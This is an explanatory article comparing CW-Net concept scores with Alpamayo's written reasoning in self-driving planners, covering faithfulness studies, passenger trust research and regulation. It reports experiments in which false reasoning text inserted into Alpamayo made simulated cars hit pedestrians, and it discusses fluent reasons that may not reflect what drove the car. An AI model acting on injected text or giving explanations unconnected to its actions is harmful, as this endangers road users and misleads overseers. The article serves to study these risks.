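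NVIDIA describes using a grader called AlpaJudge to select training examples for Alpamayo 2 and to reward good reasoning. It calibrated the grader against human judgements. AlpaJudge, too, measures the quality of the text, which improved in the 2025 experiment while consistency fell. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a consistency score for Alpamayo 2. In *LLM Info*, it claims that written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable", but a high reasoning grade is not enough to support that claim.

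### Motional's dataset of driving reasons

Motional (2026) released a dataset of written driving reasons, nuReasoning, on 8 September, six days after *Nature* published the CW-Net article. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, describe 20,000 clips of difficult driving, each 20 seconds long, from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. The clips include camera and lidar data, maps and labelled objects, along with three types of reasoning:

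- **Spatial:** where other road users are and how they are moving.
- **Decision:** what the car did and which parts of the scene explain it.
- **Counterfactual:** whether other actions would have been safe, unsafe or merely worse.

Google's Gemini models drafted the reasoning labels for decisions and counterfactuals, and experts reviewed them. Before any corrections, the experts agreed with 85% of the decision labels and 76% of the counterfactual ones. Gemini had access to the path the car went on to take, so Huang and colleagues caution that the decision labels explain observed behaviour but do not reveal what the driver was thinking.

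The researchers also trained a vision-language-action model, nuVLA. It scored 65.0 out of 100 for planning when trained without reasoning labels and 73.1 when trained with all three types. It generated no text while planning in either case, so the labels helped by changing what the model learned from the images. A separate version that generated its reasons before planning scored 70.2, while a comparable version that generated no text scored 70.9. Generating the reasons made planning take about 8.5 times as long.

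This affects how to read NVIDIA's results. Training on written reasons reduced Alpamayo-R1's path error in difficult scenes from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, which might seem to show that the car was acting on its reasoning. The nuVLA result shows that a model can benefit from such training without producing a sentence. (The nuVLA tests were only open-loop.)

The dataset suggests that Motional is working on systems that use a language model to turn camera images into a path, which fits its reported move towards a single learned system. It does not show what software the company's robotaxis run. The nuReasoning and CW-Net papers share no authors, and nuVLA's planner is trained on the sentences rather than displaying them to the driver.

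### Understandable and possibly inaccurate

Motional objects that explanations in sentences may be understandable but inaccurate. A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any manoeuvre, and a reader cannot easily tell whether that reason shaped the car's path or only fits it. An odd percentage may at least prompt a driver to ask what it means.

Explanations in sentences can cover things that a fixed list of concepts leaves out. None of CW-Net's concepts covers a narrow lane, a worker directing traffic or a school bus, but a sentence can name any of them. A sentence can also relate things to each other, as in "wait for the pedestrian to clear the crossing, then turn", which would be hard to express with eight or ten percentages.

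People can also ask a language model questions. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super can answer questions about the scene, so an engineer who reads that the car is yielding could ask whether there is a cyclist on the right. CW-Net's display can't answer a question that nobody anticipated. But the language model generates its answer as new text, and a correct answer about the cyclist does not show that the cyclist affected the car's path.

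### Experiments that change the text

Researchers can test the objection by replacing a model's reasoning with other text, keeping the images the same, and checking whether the path changes. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Uber with Alpamayo and another model, ORION, in a driving simulator.

ORION's text matched its driving well because both responded to the same images, but the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Inserting a passage that had accompanied braking shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

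Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the false text about a car ahead was repeated at every step, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

A model that acts on the sentences it generates can also act on false ones. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on a simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it had always stopped when it used its own reasoning. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane, presumably because the images were less ambiguous. A false concept score can affect CW-Net's main version in the same way.

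The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which may have made it rely more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real roads in the format Alpamayo expects. They measured how far each edit moved the path, on average, beyond the effect of a harmless rewording:

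| Change to the reasoning | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.01 m | 0.67 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.10 m | 0.44 m |
| Use the decision from another scene | 0.48 m | 0.11 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.60 m | 0.04 m |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.64 m | 0.26 m |

AutoVLA, a model from another group, was more sensitive to whether there was any text than to most changes in its meaning. But false reasoning changed the path Alpamayo 1.5 chose, while deleting the reasoning made almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that the images usually gave the action expert enough information, and the text mattered mainly when it conflicted with them.

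Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak, because the edit with the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 had 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras has almost no information to drive by. The same edit moved the end of the path by about 2 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text "strongly causal", and the two studies disagree mainly about what to compare the effect with.

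They also agree that the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had no reinforcement learning, generally responded less to the meaning of the text than Alpamayo 1.5 did. This is some evidence that NVIDIA's consistency training made the text affect the driving more, as well as match it better, though Alpamayo 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model.

When Alpamayo 1.5's own text mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This result is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's consistency scores. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a car that nudges left around a lorry and returns to its lane can end up slightly to the right. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset, but its left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions.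 AutoVLA also provides further evidence that text can agree with the driving while having little effect on it.

An earlier study by Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training models with and without written reasoning. Manalu and colleagues report that the models trained without it still planned well, and that Song's team proposed that reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". Alpamayo 1.5's response to false text shows that this does not hold for every model.

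### One stop with no visible cause

Suppose a car stops on an empty road, as the CW-Net car did where the traffic cone had stood. With invented but realistic displays, the two systems might compare like this:

| | CW-Net, main version | Alpamayo |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver sees | "Approaching stopped vehicle" at 80%, other scores low | "Slow down for the speed bump ahead" |
| What it offers | A warning that the car may stop wherever this score is high | A particular object to look for |
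| How it can mislead | The score may reflect something other than a vehicle, or a low score may have mattered more | The images may have stopped the car, with the sentence playing little part |
| How an engineer can check | Lower the score and rank the paths again | Delete or replace the sentence and generate the path again |

Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty suburban road in simulation. The car got stuck in all four trials, and its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with text about accelerating, the car completed the route every time.

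Kenny and colleagues reported no comparable test of CW-Net's concept score at the cone, so for this kind of stop there is more direct evidence about Alpamayo's sentence than about CW-Net's score. That evidence is still incomplete, because an instruction to accelerate might get the car moving even if the images had caused it to stop. Only deleting the false sentence could show whether the car would stay stopped without it.

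CW-Net's display also makes it easier for a driver to notice that the system may have missed something. It shows a score for every concept on its list, so a driver can spot a suspiciously low one, as in the cyclist case. NVIDIA trains Alpamayo to mention only what matters to the decision. If its sentence leaves out a cyclist, the model may have failed to detect the cyclist or may have determined that the cyclist was not in the way. A driver could ask which it was, but would not have time in the second or two before a collision.

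### CW-Net inside a vision-language-action model

Kenny and colleagues expect that engineers could apply CW-Net to vision-language-action models as well. Nobody appears to have published an attempt.

Alpamayo would need some adapting, because CW-Net replaces the layer that ranks candidate paths, while Alpamayo's action expert generates a path directly. The action expert could generate several paths, as it already does when NVIDIA measures path error over six attempts, and a concept-based layer could choose among them. NVIDIA's 15 driving decisions could supply some of the concept labels. The concept scores would then determine which path the car follows, and Alpamayo's sentence could describe things no concept covers.

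As in the original CW-Net, the concept scores would not explain where the candidate paths came from. If the action expert had received a false sentence about a speed bump, the car might slow down in all six paths, and the scores would not show why.

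## Use by safety drivers, passengers and engineers

An explanation can help only if it comes in time to change a decision. A safety driver may have a second or two to decide whether to brake. An engineer can spend a week analyzing the same stop, while a passenger in a driverless robotaxi cannot brake at all.

| Reader | Decision an explanation could change | Time to understand it | Tests of CW-Net |
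|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Take over now, or approach more slowly next time | A second or two, or the minutes between runs | Three road cases with an experienced driver |
| Passenger | Ask the car to stop, call for help, or book another ride | Seconds to days | None with robotaxi riders |
| Engineer | Which test to run next, and which part to repair | Hours or days | The same road cases, and predictions by nine Motional experts |

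### Safety drivers

MIT AeroAstro suggests that a safety driver who knows the planner ignores cyclists could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner. The driver can plan between runs to slow down, but taking over requires reading the screen while the car is moving.

The driver then has a second or two to find the right percentage among eight or ten, remember whether it is high or low for that concept, and compare it with the road. According to The Rundown, the CW-Net project page stated on 6 September 2026 that production displays must avoid distracting the driver. The page also described CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner.

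The restriction to one planner affects drivers as well as researchers, because what a driver learns about the scores applies only to one trained network. If engineers retrain the planner, the car may start to brake at a score of 60% instead of 80%, and the driver's past experience would be misleading.

*To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier driving-simulator study by Koo and colleagues, who compared messages about what the car was doing ("The car is braking") with messages about the reason ("Pedestrians ahead"). People drove poorly when told only what the car was doing. They drove better when told only the reason, which they preferred. They drove most safely when told both, although this made them feel worse.

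CW-Net's display shows both what the car is doing ("stopped", "slow" and "left") and a possible reason for it ("close to cyclist"). A driver can already feel the car slowing, so a simpler display could drop the motion concepts and show only three or four numbers.

Other displays use no numbers. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) reviews several that show how uncertain the automation is. Kunze and colleagues used a strip of light and a vibrating seat, which left people freer to watch the road. Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how well the car could cope. People who saw the bars took over faster and trusted the car less, and a company may want both effects in its safety drivers.

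A test car could use CW-Net's scores to give a similar warning. Software would switch on a light whenever the perception system listed a cyclist near the planned path but the "close to cyclist" score stayed near zero, so the driver would no longer have to notice that the score had failed to rise. However, the classifier often missed cyclists in the 2024 validation data. With the parallel version, the light might therefore come on when the planner was responding to a cyclist correctly, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

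A simpler solution is for someone else to read the screen. Kenny and colleagues already had a support engineer in the car, who could watch the percentages and warn the driver before the next run. This works for a test team but not for a private owner who supervises a car alone.

### Passengers

Tomov's article opens with a robotaxi that stops on a clear road, leaving its passenger to wonder whether it has detected a hazard or broken down. A good explanation could help the passenger decide whether to wait or call for help, and could affect whether they ride again. Nobody has reported testing CW-Net on robotaxi riders, so the closest evidence comes from studies of other explanations, most of which used videos.

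Passengers may not want an explanation for every manoeuvre. Shen and colleagues showed 18 people, most of them students, 38 short driving clips and asked them to rate how necessary an explanation was for each, from 1 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 across the clips. People also disagreed about the same clip, with an average standard deviation of 2.97. They agreed most about a clip of sudden braking and least about one of a car gradually speeding up.

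Shen and colleagues found that near-crashes had the highest correlation with the need for an explanation of any type of scene, but the correlation was only 0.18, which means near-crashes accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. For scenes with pedestrians the correlation was 0.02. These figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that explanations are highly necessary in near-crashes. Drivers whom the researchers classed as aggressive gave ratings 18% lower than cautious ones, which suggests that the need for an explanation depends on the person as well as the scene.

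The researchers also compiled 1,103 clips, each about ten seconds long, from recordings of braking. Five students marked when each clip needed an explanation and scored how badly it needed one. A network trained on these scores could predict the need from live video, but not very well. On a measure called AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is normally chance, it reached 0.68 for the clips with the greatest need, compared with 0.54 for random guessing. A robotaxi that relied on it would often explain routine driving or stay silent when a rider was worried.

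Passengers could instead ask for an explanation when they want one. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025), 17 people first questioned a car about six driving videos, while a hidden researcher typed the answers. The participants asked more than 300 questions. They wanted to know what the car had noticed and what it could do, and some disputed its decisions after a crash or near-crash.

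A second study divided 83 people into four groups and tested how well they understood the scenes:

| What participants received | Median score for understanding the scenes |
|---|---|
| Video only | 56.74 |
| Video and a chatbot that answered questions | 58.33 |
| Video and a prepared explanation | 65.07 |
| Video, a prepared explanation and the chatbot | 65.07 |

The chatbot alone made little difference, partly because people did not ask about what they had missed. Only 42% of that group's questions were about the scene, so a rider who has to ask may never learn an important fact about it. The chatbot answered roughly 95% of questions about the scene correctly, but only 61% of other questions, such as how self-driving cars work in general.

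Molaei and colleagues used recordings of human drivers and took the explanations from experts' descriptions of the events. Their results therefore show that prepared text helps people understand a traffic scene, but not whether it helps them understand a planner, which may have stopped the car for a reason no expert would think of.

A screen may be the wrong place for the explanation. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that passengers expect to do other things during the ride, so they may miss a visual message when it matters. The researchers therefore used spoken explanations in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Some riders need spoken explanations. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people said they routinely trust taxi drivers and strangers, but they still wanted to know what a driverless car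 was doing. A list of ten changing percentages would be tiresome to listen to, whereas "Stopping for a cyclist" takes about a second to say.

Explanations are also only one influence on riders' trust. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026), robotaxi users based their trust on their own rides, government oversight and what they knew about the technology. One user trusted the cars because of a rough understanding of the algorithms' limits. Users also complained that robotaxis wait until the vehicle ahead has fully started moving, which lets other drivers cut in. Riders would still have to wait even if CW-Net explained the delay.

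Explanations can be tested on real rides. In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) report field studies of automated vehicles in real traffic, in which they recorded the brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, faces and voices of 144 participants. A similar study could give half the riders a short spoken reason each time the car braked and compare how the two groups reacted.

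### Wrong explanations and calibrated trust

Colley and colleagues define calibrated trust as trust that is appropriate to what the automated system can do. Too little trust leads people to avoid a car that would have served them well, and too much leads them to stop watching a car that needs supervision.

Trust has to fit each situation separately. A simple measure of how badly it fits is

E = (1/n) Σ |tᵢ − sᵢ|

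where tᵢ is the chance a person gives the planner of handling situation i correctly, sᵢ is how often it really does, and n is the number of situations. Suppose a planner handles parked vehicles 99% of the time and cyclists never. A driver who expects success 90% of the time in both situations has an error of (0.09 + 0.90) / 2, or about 0.50. If an explanation lowers the driver's expectation for cyclists to 20%, the error falls to about 0.15. The driver now trusts the car less on average, and is safer for it.

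A wrong explanation can make this error larger in either direction, depending on whether the person notices the mistake. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied mistakes that people could see. They showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly and explained its actions in speech and text. Each person watched nine scenes, each in three versions. In the first version, the explanation was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second, the car gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In the third, it also misdescribed its own action, such as announcing a merge while braking.

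| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants' confidence in the driving fell, because the driving was identical. But the reaction was fairly reasonable, since a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misidentified what is in front of it, and a passenger has little other evidence of how well it detects people. Confidence may also have fallen more than it would on a real ride, because each participant could compare the wrong explanation of a scene with the accurate one.

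CW-Net's many false alarms would produce visible mismatches of this kind. A rider who saw every flag might therefore lose confidence in a car that was driving well, although losing confidence would have been right at the traffic cone.

Wrong explanations are more dangerous when people don't notice the mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. The researchers attributed this to a halo effect, in which people assume that a system that seems good in one respect is good in others. Studies of whether explanations make people rely too much on AI have given conflicting results.

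In the cyclist test, a classifier with so many false alarms could easily have shown "close to cyclist" at 80% by chance. That label would have matched what the driver could see and made the driver more confident, without good reason, that the planner was responding to the cyclist.

People may trust self-driving cars too much even without a misleading display. Colley and colleagues had 216 people watch a video of a ride through the city of Ulm and imagine that the car was driving itself. Different combinations of coloured overlays showed the objects the car had detected, its predictions of what other road users would do, and its planned path. People who saw no predictions gave an average rating of 5.65 out of 7 for agreement that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation. Nobody could know that from one video, and the researchers conclude that there was overtrust.

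The displays mostly made people more doubtful. Agreement that the car recognised every pedestrian fell to 4.51 when the predictions were on screen. Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5 and did not make people any surer of what the car would do next. Showing the predictions also raised mental workload from 9.89 to 12.40 on a 20-point scale. These results are evidence against the idea that any display of a car's inner workings makes people trust it too much. They can't show whether people's trust was better calibrated, because the study did not compare that trust with a real automated car's performance.

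### Engineers

Engineers can use an explanation that would be too slow or too unreliable for a driver. In MIT AeroAstro's announcement, Kenny says real-time concept data "lets you test the system during deployment". The Rundown describes the benefit as turning a guess into a testable hypothesis. For example, "the car brakes at odd moments" is too vague to test, but "the car brakes when the stopped-vehicle score is high" predicts that it will drive on when the score is low, which an engineer can disprove within minutes using a recorded drive.

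A score can save work even if it often points to the wrong cause. Suppose a stop has ten equally likely causes and each takes half a day to test. An engineer who tests them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average. If the concept scores pick out the right cause 40% of the time, the engineer tests that cause first and needs

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (1 + 5) = 4 tests

on average, because after a wrong lead it takes another five to search the remaining nine causes. The scores were wrong more often than right, and still saved most of a day. A driver who acts on a wrong score may not get a second attempt.

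To find the faulty part, the engineer also needs a record of what the other parts of the software did just before the stop. It is easiest to work backwards from the car's movement:

1. **Compare the path the car followed with the one the planner chose.** If the planner's path continued and the car stopped, Lab2Car or the emergency brake caused the stop.
2. **Look at all the candidate paths.** If every path that drives on is a bad one, the trajectory generator needs repair.
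3. **Compare the concept scores with perception's list of objects and the video.** A vehicle that is on the list but not in the video points to perception. If the list is correct and the score is wrong, the fault is probably in the encoders or the classifier.
4. **Check how the reward layer ranked the paths.** If good candidates were available and their scores were right, the reward layer weighed those scores badly.

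The engineer should go through all four steps even after finding a fault. In the cyclist case, the first step would have led the engineer to the emergency brake, which was working properly. The serious fault was further back, in the planner's inputs.

The display in the test car shows scores only for the chosen path, which is not enough information for these checks. Saving ten scores for each of 146 candidate paths would produce 1,460 numbers per decision. If the planner makes ten decisions a second and each number takes four bytes, the scores would take up about 210 megabytes an hour, which is small compared with the camera recordings.

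With such a log, an engineer can search many drives at once. A query might find every moment when the car slowed, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" was above 70%, and the perception system listed no stationary vehicle within 30 metres. If most of the results come from right-hand bends, the engineer has a much better lead than a single odd stop. After a repair, the engineer can rerun the query to check whether the stops have become rarer.

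There is still little evidence that engineers benefit. Nobody has published how long the repair at the traffic cone took, or how long it would have taken without the scores. The nine Motional experts in the later online study predicted the car's behaviour but did not diagnose faults. Researchers could test the benefit directly by planting known faults in several copies of a planner, giving the concept scores to half of a group of engineers, and timing how long each half took to find the faulty part.

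### What regulators require

Tomov expects regulators to ask for more transparency about AI, and suggests that technology like CW-Net "could transition from research to a requirement". The main laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom give his prediction limited support. They mostly cover whether an automated vehicle is safe and what happened when something went wrong, and none of those described here, as adopted, requires a car to explain each decision to the people inside it.

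Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain US crashes that involve automated driving. A company can describe the crash, the vehicles and the injuries without knowing why the planner chose the car's path.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to what Tomov has in mind. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. But Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by EU approval rules from most of the Act, including Article 13. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. If those rules require transparency from robotaxis, this may benefit the car's operator more than the passenger. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require the car to record events such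 as emergency manoeuvres.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For cars that may hand control back to a person, it provides for a "transition demand", a warning to take over within a set time. The warning must tell the person when to act, but it does not have to give a reason. The Act also creates inspectors who can investigate incidents to learn from them.

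Under laws of this kind, CW-Net's log would be more useful than its screen. An inspector investigating why a robotaxi hit a cyclist would have time to read 1,460 scores and could see whether the planner was responding to the cyclist at all. Detailed rules under the EU and UK laws could require such records without new legislation.

If a rule required only "an explanation", a company could comply with explanations that had no effect on the car. It could install the parallel version of CW-Net, or a language model that writes a sensible sentence about every stop. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to show, on recorded drives, that changing the concept score or the sentence changes the planner's choice.
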